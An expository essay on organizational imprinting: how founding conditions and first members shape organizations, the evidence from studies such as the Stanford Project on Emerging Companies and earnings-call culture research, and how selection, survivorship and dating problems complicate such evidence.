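# How founding conditions and first members shape organizations and movements

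## What is organizational imprinting?

Organizational imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features of its surroundings in a short receptive period, usually its founding, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. These lasting features are called imprints. Sociologists use the idea to explain why people can often guess an organization's age from how it works.

The idea goes back to 1965, when the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe published *Social structure and organizations* (reprinted in 2000) in James March's *Handbook of Organizations*. Stinchcombe had noticed that organizations of the same type tend to be founded in waves, and that those from the same wave stay similar for generations. One of his cases was college fraternities, the social clubs of American students, which came in three waves: at Northern liberal arts colleges in the 1840s, in the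 South just after the Civil War, and in the early twentieth century, when Jewish and Black students, among others, founded their own because existing fraternities would not admit them. Fraternities from the same wave still had much in common long afterwards.

Stinchcombe found the same pattern across whole industries, with a strong correlation between the period in which an industry developed and its structure in his own day. Farming took its form long before there were factories, when the household was the ordinary unit of work. It still had that form in the middle of the twentieth century, even though farmers used tractors and wage labor was the norm nearly everywhere else. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *American Labor and the American Spirit* (1954), put the self-employed at about three-fourths of American farmworkers. Industries that grew up with the railroads or later relied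 far more on salaried managers, clerks and professionals.

Stinchcombe defined an organization as a stable set of social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously. This definition includes political parties but excludes a committee for one candidate's campaign, which is too short-lived, and families and ethnic groups, which serve many purposes at once. He used "social structure" to mean any stable characteristic of the society outside the organization, such as laws, institutions or the makeup of the population.

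The date of founding matters because founders can build only with what their society offers them at the time. Stinchcombe's most developed example, in an essay he republished in 1986 as *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, is the urban building trade. It has specialized craftsmen, a subcontractor for each craft, craft unions, and a contract between builder and customer. Such a trade needs dense settlement, guild-like bodies that train workers outside the family, courts that enforce contracts, and wage laborers who are free to change employers. Agrarian societies normally lack these, but European cities had them before the industrial revolution, and the trade took the form there that it still has today.

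Founders also depend on whoever controls money and labor at the time. According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Stinchcombe's 1965 chapter, his explanations include the economic and technical conditions of the period, the elites who hold the necessary resources, and ties to the labor market. The chapter is equally well known for the "liability of newness", the tendency of new kinds of organization to fail because the people in and around them have not yet worked out how the new structure should work.

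This explains why organizations founded in the same period start out alike, but not why they stay alike. Stinchcombe gave three reasons for that. The old form may still be the most efficient one for its purpose. Tradition and vested interests may protect it, as they do in the building trade, where craft unions and subcontractors both have something to lose from change. Or the organization may face no competition from better forms, so it can survive even if it is out of date.

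How much the founding period explains depends on which of these reasons applies. If family farms survive because a household still runs a farm better than a corporation does, people inventing farming today would also choose family farms, and the history explains little. If the form survives because of tradition or a lack of competitors, people starting afresh would choose something else, and the founding period is part of the explanation. One way to tell these cases apart is to look at what newcomers with no ties to the old way of doing things choose. The two examples also differ in what lasted. Few of the farms of 1954 were themselves ancient, but each new farmer copied the same form, whereas a fraternity from the 1840s is the same organization throughout. Since fraternities that failed drop out of the count, survival alone could produce some of the likeness.

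### The modern definition

Stinchcombe described the pattern without calling it imprinting. Later scholars introduced the term but used it loosely, so Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik set out to define it precisely in a 2013 review, *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016), in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, quote their definition and treat it as one on which the field has begun to converge. Under this definition, an organization goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period it develops characteristics that reflect prominent features of its environment, and these persist even when the environment changes significantly.

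The building trade fits some parts of this definition better than others. Its sensitive period was the time when construction in European cities was becoming an organized business, and it took on guild training, enforceable contracts and mobile wage labor from the towns around it. It fits the persistence criterion best, since builders went on hiring separate subcontractors for the plumbing and the roof while factories and mass production transformed most other work. It fits least well the requirement that the sensitive period be brief. Unlike a company, which has a founding year, a trade takes shape over generations, and it is hard to say when its sensitive period ended.

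Each part of the definition excludes something. A company that adopts a fashionable practice and drops it when the fashion passes has no imprint, because the practice did not persist. A company that keeps an old practice in surroundings that have hardly changed has no imprint either, since the practice may simply suit those surroundings. A habit that someone invented internally, and that reflects nothing outside the company, would not count, although researchers often stretch "environment" to include the founders themselves. The definition allows for sensitive periods after the founding, such as a merger, a stock market listing or a crisis, and it does not require imprints to last forever.

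### Path dependence and cohort effects

Two neighboring ideas also connect an early moment with a late result, and writers often run them together with imprinting.

Path dependence is a process in which later feedback magnifies small or chance events until one pattern dominates. A standard example is the contest between two home videotape formats, Sony's Betamax, released in 1975, and JVC's VHS, released in 1976. Both were sold to the same customers under much the same conditions. As VHS pulled ahead in sales, rental shops had reason to stock more VHS tapes, which encouraged new buyers to choose VHS machines. Betamax was all but finished within about a decade. Starting conditions cannot explain the outcome, because both formats shared them. It resulted mostly from the later feedback, whereas in imprinting the decisive influence is strong at the outset and only needs to be preserved.

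A cohort effect is a difference, whatever its cause, between people born or organizations founded at different times. Imprinting is one of several possible causes. People born in a baby boom meet crowded schools at six, a crowded job market at twenty and strained pension funds at sixty-five. The size of their cohort causes these problems at each age, so this cohort effect comes from neither an imprint left in infancy nor a chance event whose effects grew.

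The Paris Opera, which the sociologist Victoria Johnson studied in 2007, fits imprinting alone. The poet Pierre Perrin obtained a privilege for it from Louis XIV in 1669. He borrowed the form of the royal academy, which the king's government favored for the arts and sciences, and combined it with that of a commercial theater. The Opera is still a state institution, long after the monarchy that chartered it disappeared. This isn't a cohort effect, because it involves only one organization. Nor did later feedback amplify a small accident, since the royal academy was the dominant model of its time and had the most powerful backer in France.

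In practice, an imprint may set off feedback, as when a company that began with engineers in charge attracts more engineers, who promote others like themselves. The effects of the founding and the feedback are then hard to separate, and a study cannot separate them by comparing only the first year with the twentieth.

### Birds, genes and institutions

The term "imprinting" comes from the study of animals. Thomas More described the behavior in *Utopia* in 1516, in chicks hatched in incubators, as Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues recount in *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*. It entered the scientific literature in 1873, when Douglas Spalding reported that young chicks follow the first moving object they see. The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous through his experiments on newly hatched waterfowl and gave it the German name *Prägung*,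 the word for stamping a coin. Lorenz held that this kind of learning needs no reward and cannot be undone. *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, a 2019 survey, repeats the first claim. In its account, a young bird learns an object's characteristics simply through exposure during a sensitive period around hatching, and afterwards recognizes and approaches that object.

Organization scholars adopted Lorenz's ideas of a sensitive period and a lasting result, but have mostly dropped his claim that imprinting is irreversible. Marquis and Tilcsik expressly distance the concept from permanence, and biologists have also questioned whether imprinting in birds is irreversible. Biologists are also unsure whether imprinting is a single phenomenon, so organization scholars did not borrow a settled mechanism along with the term. Chamberlain and colleagues reviewed 192 experiments, on subjects ranging from ducklings'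 attachment to a parent to the return of salmon to their home waters, and concluded that differences in method make it hard to establish whether the various forms of imprinting share a mechanism.

A second comparison is the founder effect in genetics, which the biologist Ernst Mayr described in 1942. When a few individuals start a new population, they carry only a small sample of the gene variants in the population they left, and by chance that sample can be quite different from the whole. Suppose a rare variant makes up 1 percent of the copies of some gene in the parent population. Ten settlers, with two copies each, have twenty copies. The chance that none of the twenty is the rare variant is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent, and the new population then starts without it. If exactly one is the variant, its frequency rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the settlers' descendants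 marry mostly among themselves, the unusual frequency can last for centuries. The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have an unusually high rate of Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a rare form of dwarfism, and geneticists have traced it to a single couple among the eighteenth-century settlers.

Imprinting in birds depends on what surrounds the young animal, while the founder effect depends on which individuals happen to be there at the start. Both kinds of influence can shape a new organization. Its first few members are not a representative sample of their profession, and if three of the first five come from the same former employer, most of them bring that employer's habits from the first day. Isolation helps preserve the effects of this starting mix in organizations, as it does in populations.

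Firms can also pass imprints on to the firms that descend from them. *Imprinting through inheritance* follows several family trees of firms across two eras with different conditions and values, and measures each generation's inclination toward entrepreneurship. Conditions in the founding era strongly influenced the first generation but not later ones, each of which resembled the generation before it. If this holds more widely, an era's conditions influence later firms only through their parent firms, and that influence would end if the line of descent were broken.

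But the analogy fails at several points. Unlike settlers, who don't choose their genes, founders choose their models, as Perrin did. Companies also often copy practices that seem to work well in unrelated companies, whereas an animal population can't copy a useful gene from an unrelated species. An organization can also amend its charter, replace its staff or decide that an old principle no longer applies. *Geçmişin Mirası* (Öztürk, 2022), a Turkish review of the field, describes a study of the Gallagher group in New Zealand, whose managers deliberately prioritized some of the company's inherited strategic guidelines and suspended others as conditions and goals changed. They retold the company's history to justify these choices.

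Favero and colleagues object for this reason to the image of an environment that "stamps" itself on an organization. The image makes imprinting look automatic and hides the founders who spread and defend their own way of seeing things, as well as the colleagues who push for another. They want the company's past treated as something its members keep reinterpreting, often during a conflict. The objection has force, and the image is doubtful even for birds. According to *Imprinting and Attachment*, a chick that has not yet imprinted on anything calls and moves about as if looking for its mother, and so helps determine what it will learn. Still, imprinting can occur even when people have choices. Perrin chose among the models that France had in 1669, and a rule that members could change at any meeting may last a century because nobody calls a vote on it.

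### What can carry an imprint

Researchers now look for imprints beyond the industries and fraternities with which Stinchcombe began. Öztürk uses a scheme from Marquis and Tilcsik to sort 55 studies from 2013 to 2022 by what carries the imprint: an industry or community of organizations, a single organization, a component of one such as a job, or a person. A job carries an imprint when the first person to hold it shapes what everyone expects of the next. Among the studies of people, one found that those who had entered the workforce in hard economic times were more satisfied with their jobs many years later than those who had started in good times. Imprints can come from economic and technological conditions, institutions and individuals, especially founders.

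Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015), in *What's Past Is Prologue*, reviewed 119 studies of imprinting and found that as the idea spread through so many fields, scholars' understanding of its nature, sources and mechanisms became less clear. They proposed distinguishing how an imprint forms, how it later persists, grows, fades or changes into something else, and how it affects outcomes such as growth and survival. Most research has not followed an imprint through all three stages. The typical study measures some feature at the founding and an outcome years later, then reports how closely the two are correlated without examining the years between. Such a correlation would appear if founding conditions leave a lasting mark, but also if a third factor, such as a founder's wealth or a favorable location, shaped both the founding feature and the outcome.

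## How much of a company's later character is set at its founding?

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is one of the few studies to compare what founders intended with what their companies became. It followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s until June 2001. The researchers asked founders what kind of organization they had set out to build, asked the current chief executives what kind they were running, and then recorded which firms failed and which prospered. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reports the results most directly relevant to imprinting.

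### Blueprints in Silicon Valley

The firms were at most ten years old when they entered the sample and had at least ten employees. They worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical or biological technology. Of the 186 chief executives who agreed to take part, nine ran subsidiaries, which left 177 independent firms. The researchers completed the required interviews at 156 of these. Because all the firms came from one region and one broad sector, they faced much the same labor market and laws, so differences between them are easier to trace to the founders.

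Interviewers asked each founder whether he or she had "an organizational model or blueprint in ..." at the start. The answers varied along three dimensions. The first was what would attach people to the firm: interesting work, a sense of belonging that the researchers call love, or money. The second was whether to hire people for their skills at the immediate task, their long-term potential or their fit with the firm. The third was whether to control work through peers and a shared culture, professional norms, formal procedures or direct oversight. These options allow 36 combinations, but the founders' answers clustered in a few, and the researchers named five blueprints.

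| Blueprint | What attaches staff | Whom to hire | How work is controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms |
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight |

Almost half of the founders (70 of 156) matched none of the five blueprints exactly, and the researchers put them in a group called "nontype". The next table shows how many firms began with each blueprint, what had happened to that blueprint by the time of the interviews, and how many chief executives held it then.

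| Blueprint | Firms at founding | Same type at interview | Moved to a different named type | Moved to nontype | Firms at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 13 | 11 | 37 |
| Star | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Nontype | 70 | 48 | 22 | – | 71 |
| All firms | 156 | 94 | 39 | 23 | 156 |

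The founder's and chief executive's blueprints were of the same type in 94 firms, or 60 percent. If their answers had been unrelated, about 46 firms would have matched, so the founders' blueprints tended to persist. But of the 86 firms that began with one of the five named blueprints, only 46 still had it. The most common move between named types was from engineering to bureaucracy, which 12 firms made, and the number of bureaucracies rose from 8 to 26. No firm moved from another named type to commitment.

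Hannan and colleagues also report that 49 percent of the firms changed their blueprint, which conflicts with 60 percent staying the same. They do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from the residual "nontype" group. That group covers 31 different combinations, so a firm could switch from one to another and still count as nontype both times. In their separate count, which splits firms by whether they had hired an outside chief executive, 75 firms changed, compared with 62 in the table. The other 13 would then be among the 48 that were nontype at both dates. If so, 81 of the 156 firms, just over half, kept the founder's blueprint in every respect.

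Blueprints also changed more often at firms that had appointed a chief executive from outside. Of those 60 firms, 42 (70 percent) had a changed blueprint, compared with 33 of the other 96 (34 percent). The founder was presumably still running some of those 96 firms, so a match between the two interviews may show only that one person's opinions had stayed the same. And because the interviews recorded assumptions rather than practices, a new chief executive who described a different blueprint had not necessarily changed how the company worked.

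A finding about bureaucracy avoids both problems because it uses a separate measure of how much administration each firm had at the time of the interviews. In an earlier paper from the project, founders' original premises strongly predicted that measure, while the current chief executives' premises did not. This is the project's best evidence for imprinting. It also answers the worry that founders, recalling their intentions years later, changed their accounts to fit what the company had become. If people had been doing that, the current chief executives' accounts should have matched the company best.

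### The cost of changing a blueprint

After the interviews, the researchers tracked which firms failed. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished without a trace, or was bought in a sale that press reports and analysts treated as a defeat. By mid-2001, 28 of the 154 firms they could analyze had failed. They then estimated the hazard of failure, the rate at which firms still in business fail from month to month.

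Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the failure rate, whether or not the firm had also hired an outside chief executive. Firms that hired an outsider but kept the blueprint failed at about the same rate as firms that had done neither. Hannan and colleagues conclude that employees see a company's identity more in the terms on which they work than in who leads them. When the blueprint changes, people no longer have the kind of workplace they joined for, and in the Silicon Valley of the late 1990s they could easily leave.

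These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 28 failures. For firms that changed their blueprint, the published test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 times the normal hazard. Only 18 firms hired an outsider and kept the blueprint, and their interval runs from about a sixth of the normal hazard to nearly five times. The study therefore found no sign that outside chief executives endanger young firms, but it could easily have missed a sizable effect.

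The results for other measures of success are mixed. Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on a firm's chance of listing on the stock market. But among the 42 firms that listed after joining the sample, those that had changed their blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive grew in market value about 5 percent a month more slowly than those that had done neither. Compounded over three years, that difference would make an unchanged firm worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed its blueprint, which seems too large an effect to attribute to employment practices alone.

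The main difficulty is confounding, because a firm in trouble may rewrite its blueprint to save itself and then fail anyway. The researchers counted only failures that came after the interviews, so the failure itself could not have caused the change, but an earlier slow decline could still have caused both. They offer some evidence against this. Apart from industry, revenue and age, which they had already taken into account, nothing they measured predicted which firms would change. Investors did not value the changed firms any lower on their first day of trading, though they might have if the weakness had been visible. Another of the project's papers found that changing the blueprint increased staff turnover, even after allowing for layoffs, changes of executives, and legal or financial turmoil. It seems likely that changing the blueprint does make failure more likely, though probably by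 less than the headline figures.

The choice of blueprint also mattered. None of the 11 firms founded on the commitment model failed, and they went public at about three times the rate of firms founded on the engineering model. The lack of failures could be luck, since 18 percent of all the firms failed, and 11 firms with that average risk would all survive about one time in nine. The sample also left out any commitment firm that collapsed before reaching ten employees. After going public, commitment firms grew no faster than engineering firms, while firms founded on the star model outgrew every other type.

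### Culture in earnings calls

The Stanford firms were few and young. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, uses a far larger dataset, covering 6,917 listed companies from 2002 to 2021. It measures culture from earnings calls, the regular conference calls in which a company's executives discuss results with financial analysts. A machine-learning method from earlier work, which starts from a few seed words and finds others that appear in similar contexts, produced a dictionary for each of five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. Each company has a yearly score for each value, based on the use of these words in the question-and-answer part of its calls. The sum of the five is the company's culture score for that year, and the dataset contains 55,377 of these yearly totals.

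A company has a "strong culture" in this sense if its executives often talk in these terms, whether or not it treats its staff with respect.

The scores were fairly stable. Each year, Li and colleagues sorted the companies into four equal groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The gap between the top and bottom groups started at 14.2 points, about as large as the average company's score, and a little over half of it (8.1 points) remained after ten years. Most of the narrowing came in the first few years, as one would expect if part of each year's score is noise.

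The researchers then asked how much of the variation was associated with the company, its chief executive and the calendar year. In a sample of 2,587 larger companies, the company accounted for 86 percent, the chief executive for 13 percent and the year for 1 percent. These figures divide up only the variation their statistical model could explain, about three-quarters of the total. The effects of company and chief executive are also hard to separate, because most chief executives in the data led only one company. On its own, the chief executive's identity explained 60 percent of the variation, and the company's identity explained 61 percent. To separate them, the researchers turned to 122 companies connected by executives who had led more than one of them. In that group, the company's share rose to 95 percent and the chief executive's fell to 1 percent. But among companies that had left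 the stock exchange for reasons other than a merger, the company's share was 68 percent, the chief executive's 29 percent and the year's 2 percent.

The company's large share does not establish the influence of its founding, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign of that influence. Their calculation picks up anything about a company that held steady between 2002 and 2021. If a manufacturer founded in 1950 transformed its culture in 1990 and then kept the new one, its scores would be perfectly stable. All of that stability would count toward the company's share, even though nothing remained from 1950. Stable differences between industries would count too, since drug makers will talk about innovation more than supermarkets do every year, whoever founded them. The same method attributes 89 percent of the explained variation in companies' debt levels to the company.

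A second, more direct test covered 1,236 companies that listed in 2002 or later. The researchers treated each company's score in its year of listing as its "initial culture" and checked how well it predicted later scores. With industry, year, size, profitability and other traits held constant, companies whose initial score was one standard deviation higher had later scores 0.452 standard deviations higher on average. None of the other traits predicted later scores nearly as strongly.

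However, companies usually list years after they are founded. Among those with known founding dates, the median age at listing was nine years and the average nearly eighteen, by which time a company may have replaced most of its early staff. When the researchers kept only companies that had listed within ten years of their founding, the link was somewhat weaker but still clear. The average company also had only about five annual scores, a short period for judging what lasts.

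In the simplest version of the test, the influence of initial culture weakened so slowly that the researchers calculated it would take more than 22,300 years to disappear. That figure needs careful reading because it comes from extending a logarithmic curve far beyond the data. Such a curve drops quickly at first and then flattens, so it takes a very long time to reach zero even when much of the effect disappears early. By the same estimates, nearly a quarter of the influence is gone ten years after listing.

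With all the controls in place, the decay was too small to distinguish from zero in the full sample. It became clear when the researchers excluded the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, with about a third of the influence fading within ten years. Some simpler versions of the analysis show decay even with those years included, so the founders' presence does not fully account for the difference, but it does seem to preserve the early culture. The comparison may understate this effect because the list of founders covers only companies that have belonged to the S&P 1500 index, so some founders of smaller companies may have stayed in the group meant to exclude them.

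Only the study's data on the founders' own lives reach back to the founding. Founders who entered the job market during a recession built companies whose first recorded scores were roughly a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Founders whose surnames suggested ancestry in countries where people tend to be uncomfortable with uncertainty built companies with higher scores. The companies cannot have caused these facts about their founders, which predate them. But the effects are modest, and most of these companies' first recorded scores date from long after the founding.

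A third result, that founders from racially diverse counties built stronger cultures, looks unreliable. The researchers define a diversity index over five racial groups, which cannot exceed 0.8, but they report an average of 0.86. They may have used the index of concentration by mistake, in which case the result would link stronger cultures to less diverse counties.

Employees' accounts give weaker support. When Li and colleagues scored employees' Glassdoor reviews, a listed company's initial culture still predicted its later culture, but the coefficient was less than a quarter as large. Noise may explain part of the drop, since some annual scores rest on as few as ten reviews. Another likely reason is that the way executives talk to analysts changes less than life inside the company. Private companies, however, showed strong persistence in the same kind of reviews, measured from the year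 their reviews began.

### Businesses last longer than managers

What a company sells appears to be more durable than its blueprint or its culture. In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) tried to settle an argument among venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in exchange for part ownership. Some look above all for a good management team (the jockey), others for a good business (the horse). The researchers compared the early business plans of 50 companies that later listed with each company's listing documents and, where it existed, its annual report three years after that. The median company was 23 months old at the time of the plan, and about six years passed between the plan and the annual report.

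Only one of the 50 companies changed its line of business, moving from a new computing platform to an operating system. The people changed much more. At the time of listing, 72 percent of the companies had the same chief executive as in the business plan, and by the annual report 44 percent did. Only about a quarter of the next four executives were still in top posts by then. Companies also became less likely to cite the expertise of their managers or staff as what set them apart, with 46 percent doing so in their business plans and 16 percent in the later documents.

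Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a young company soon builds up patents, equipment and know-how that keep it together even if its first leaders leave. In line with this, founders were less likely to remain chief executive if the company already had patents or specialized equipment when it wrote its business plan.

The finding that one company in 50 changed its line of business depends partly on a broad definition of staying in the same business. A company could add or drop products and still qualify, and just over half of those with a later annual report had broadened their range. One firm that began with a system for small internet payments was selling online advertising and direct marketing by the time it went public, and the researchers classed this as broadening. Under a stricter definition, more than one company would count as having changed. The researchers checked their classifications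 against an independent industry directory, and the two matched for all 22 companies the directory covered. They also examined all 106 nonfinancial start-ups that went public in the United States in 2004 and found that 8 had changed their line of business, typically seven years before going public.

All of these companies did well enough to go public, so the sample leaves out start-ups that changed their business and then failed or stayed private. It also misses changes made before the business plan. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier work by Amar Bhidé on 100 fast-growing companies, many of which adjusted their original idea in the early days. The business that lasted was therefore the one in place after about two years, which may not have been the one the founders first had in mind.

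The three studies suggest that a company's line of business lasts longest and its leaders change fastest, with blueprints and culture in between. This order is approximate, because the studies cover different periods and a broad category survives more easily than a narrow one. Blueprints, for example, would have looked more durable if the Stanford researchers had counted one as unchanged whenever two of its three dimensions stayed the same. But lines of business outlast leaders by too much for definitions alone to explain. A two-year-old company's product is therefore a better guide than its leaders to what the company will be like six years later.

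Some founding conditions affect a whole business community. In 2003 Christopher Marquis studied the ties that arise between American companies when one person sits on several boards. Before air travel, directors could not easily attend meetings in distant cities, so companies recruited them locally. Marquis found that, decades after flying had removed this constraint, cities whose corporate networks had formed under it still had more local networks than cities whose networks formed later. He attributed this partly to newer companies imitating those around them. Older cities also differ from younger ones in other ways, including their industries and social clubs, and these differences may explain the result instead. But no single company could have changed the pattern by replacing its own board, which may help explain why it outlasted so many of the executives involved.

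## Could selection or survivorship produce the same pattern?

Most evidence for imprinting, including Marquis's finding about company boards, has rival explanations. An organization may still have a feature from its founding because conditions at that time had a lasting effect. But its founders may have chosen a setting that suited them, or the original conditions may have persisted. Organizations that changed may have died, or founders may misremember how things began. Comparisons of old and young organizations also have a problem with dates.

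### Founders' choices and lasting surroundings

Nobody assigns founders to towns and industries at random. Someone who wants a close-knit company may choose a town where people rarely change jobs. If the company is still close-knit twenty years later, a researcher comparing towns will attribute to the town a closeness that came partly from the founder's preference. This is confounding, because the preference influenced both the choice of town and the later company.

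The same problem arises with whole counties on the American frontier. *Persistence* (Voth 2020), a survey of economists' work on the lasting effects of history, describes research by Samuel Bazzi and colleagues, who treated rare first names as a sign of individualism. Such names were more common in frontier counties during the period of settlement, and they still are. Individualists may have moved there, but families also gave their children more unusual names after moving, so the frontier seems to have changed people as well as attracted them. A similar study of companies would follow people who found several, to see whether the same person builds differently in different settings.

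Lasting features of a place are harder to rule out as an explanation. The Soviet Union captured the German city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, in 1945, and its German residents fled or were expelled. Yet Michael Fritsch and colleagues found that the area's pattern of self-employment across industries in 2010 broadly resembled that of 1925. They suggested that the new residents had noticed where small business could succeed and passed this awareness on through half a century of communism. Voth finds geography and infrastructure more plausible, since the Soviets repaired many of the old factories. In the researchers' own analysis, self-employment in 1925 no longer predicted self-employment in 2010 once they accounted for which industries the area had in 1925.

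Towns can be tested in the same way as Stinchcombe's family farms, by looking at what people choose when they start afresh. British towns collapsed after the Roman legions left, while French towns survived. According to research by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch, which Voth cites, Britain's medieval towns then grew up at sites with better access to rivers and the coast, but French towns mostly stayed where they were. The French sites were a true legacy, because people in Britain, who could choose freely, built elsewhere.

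### The organizations that died

Sociologists who study populations of organizations much as biologists study species have a theoretical reason to expect survivors to be unusually resistant to change. Their main argument, reviewed in Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), is that organizations survive if they are reliable and accountable. That requires them to reproduce the same structure day after day, which also makes them slow to change.

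An invented example shows how much survivorship could matter. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 organizations keep their original form and 400 change it, and that 75 percent of the first group survive, compared with 25 percent of the second. About 82 percent of the survivors would then have kept their original form, compared with 60 percent of all the organizations.

| | Founded | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
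| Kept their form | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| Changed their form | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |

A researcher who studies only the survivors will find that 450 of 550, or 82 percent, kept their original form, although the true figure is 60 percent. The error depends only on the ratio of the two survival rates. Here, organizations that kept their form were three times as likely to survive, which raises the odds of having kept it from 1.5 to 1 (600 to 400) to 4.5 to 1 among survivors. If both groups had survived at the same rate, however low, the figure among survivors would also have been 60 percent.

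Survivorship can also understate persistence. If the two survival rates were swapped, 150 unchanged and 300 changed organizations would remain, and it would look as if only 33 percent had kept their form. Survivorship exaggerates persistence where change raises the risk of failure, as it seems to have done for the Silicon Valley firms in the Stanford project. In an industry whose technology is replaced every few years, it may hide how many organizations failed because they kept their original form.

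Even a count of the organizations that died is useful. If researchers know that 450 died but nothing else about them, the share of all organizations that kept their form must lie between 45 percent (if all the dead ones had changed) and 90 percent (if none had). That range is wide, but it narrows as researchers find records for more of the dead organizations. They also need to know when each one died, because an organization that closed in its second year had little time to change.

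Many samples begin too late to include organizations that failed early, a problem statisticians call left truncation. The Stanford firms had to reach ten employees to enter the study, and the companies in *Set in Stone* had to go public. Researchers can correct estimated failure rates by counting each company as at risk only from the day it entered the sample, but they still don't know what the missing companies were like at their founding.

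Hidden differences between organizations can also look like an effect of age. If half of all new companies fail at a steady 30 percent a year and the other half at 5 percent, the average failure rate falls from 17.5 percent in the first year to about 9.5 percent in the sixth. It falls because most of the fragile companies have gone, although no company has become safer. Singh and Lumsden discuss this as a rival explanation for the liability of newness, though they note that one analysis allowed for such differences and still found that failure rates fell with age.

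They also point out that researchers usually begin counting when an organization starts operating or becomes a legal entity. Attempts that collapse before then leave few traces, so studies described as following organizations from birth normally miss the earliest failures.

### Memory and dates

Founders can understate or exaggerate how much their company has changed, and not every study can check their recollections as the Stanford project did. Documents from the time, such as the business plans that Kaplan and colleagues used, are a better guide, although founders writing for investors describe the company as they want investors to see it.

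Accurate records of the beginning and the present can mislead if nobody looks at the years between. Voth describes a study of Austrian towns that suffered in the Ottoman advances on Vienna in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century these towns were no more right-wing than others. That changed after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union. Politicians had revived an old memory, but someone who compared only the sieges and recent votes would probably infer centuries of unbroken hostility. Leaders of an organization can likewise revive a founding principle that nobody has followed for decades.

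A link between early conditions and a much later outcome is also doubtful if it doesn't appear at dates in between, unless someone can explain how the effect persisted unseen. Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong found that a region's technology in 1000 BC predicts its income today. Voth objects that technology in 1000 BC is a poor predictor of technology and income in the year 0 or in 1500.

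An organization's age is the calendar year minus its founding year, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose that a company founded in 1980 had a 20-page rulebook in 2000 and a 40-page one in 2020, and that a company founded in 2000 had a 20-page rulebook in 2020. Perhaps companies add a page for each year of age. Or perhaps all companies add a page each calendar year, but have one page fewer for each year later they were founded. Both explanations fit these figures perfectly, but only the second involves a lasting effect of the founding date.

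More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose that

score = *a* × age + *p* × calendar year + *c* × founding year.

Age plus founding year always equals calendar year, so adding any number *k* to the slopes for age (*a*) and founding year (*c*) and subtracting it from the slope for calendar year (*p*) leaves every predicted score the same. The three steady trends therefore cannot be separated without an outside assumption, such as that calendar time has no effect of its own.

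If companies founded just after a change in the law differ sharply from those founded just before it, and the gap lasts, no steady trend in age or calendar time can explain it. Researchers can also measure whatever age stands for. Singh and Lumsden mention skills that help an organization survive and support from outside institutions, neither of which has to rise in step with the calendar.

### What stronger designs can establish

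Following every organization from founding to death removes most of the survivorship problem, gives the true rate at which founding features persist, and establishes the order of events. It does not explain why the founders began as they did or show whether the original surroundings still have an influence.

Studying people who move helps separate what individuals carry with them from what stays with a place or organization. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon studied trust in African regions that slave raiders had hit hard. Africans whose families came from those regions were less trusting even if they lived elsewhere, so present conditions in the regions cannot be the whole explanation. *Persistence* (2023), a review of seven such studies on the website for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, recommends comparing the children of immigrants who live in the same place. This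 holds their surroundings constant, though it cannot distinguish upbringing from genes. *Set in Stone* takes a similar approach to companies, using executives who had led more than one. But people choose where to move, and employers choose whom to hire. A manager who seeks out companies like the last one will appear to have brought along a culture that was already there.

An instrumental variable is something that influenced the founding feature and could affect the later outcome only through that feature. A law that happened to require some new charities, but not others, to have elected boards would be a candidate. A good instrument deals with confounding, but only for the organizations whose founding feature it changed, and data alone cannot prove that it affected the outcome only through that feature. Nunn's study of the slave trade and African incomes used distance to the coast as an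 instrument. In the review, the effect disappeared after controlling for how prosperous the regions had been before colonization.

Across the seven studies, a one-standard-deviation difference in the historical event was associated, on average, with a difference of roughly 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. The average was roughly 0.11 in the analyses that used instrumental variables. This gap suggests that simple correlations overstate the effects of history, though it is not an exact measure of confounding because the two averages cover different questions.

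Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp have shown that using instruments can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a shock raised a feature by 10 points long ago, 5 of those points remain, and income is 10 percent higher as a result. Researchers who can measure only the present feature will conclude that each point raises income by 2 percent, when each original point raised it by 1 percent. The faster the shock's effect on the feature fades, the larger this error. Casey and Klemp's correction reduced one well-known estimate by 9 percent and another by 45 percent.

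A founder's sudden death has nothing to do with how the company is doing, so comparing companies that lost a founder this way with similar ones whose founders lived identifies the effect of the founder's continued presence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effects of other founding conditions, because the first employees, early customers and original technology may all remain.

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign starting rules to small groups, replace the members one by one, and see which rules survive after all the original members are gone. Random assignment rules out confounding, and counting every group avoids survivorship bias. But these groups are short-lived and have no salaries or competitors, so the experiments can show that a starting rule can outlast the people who began with it, but not that it usually does in a company.

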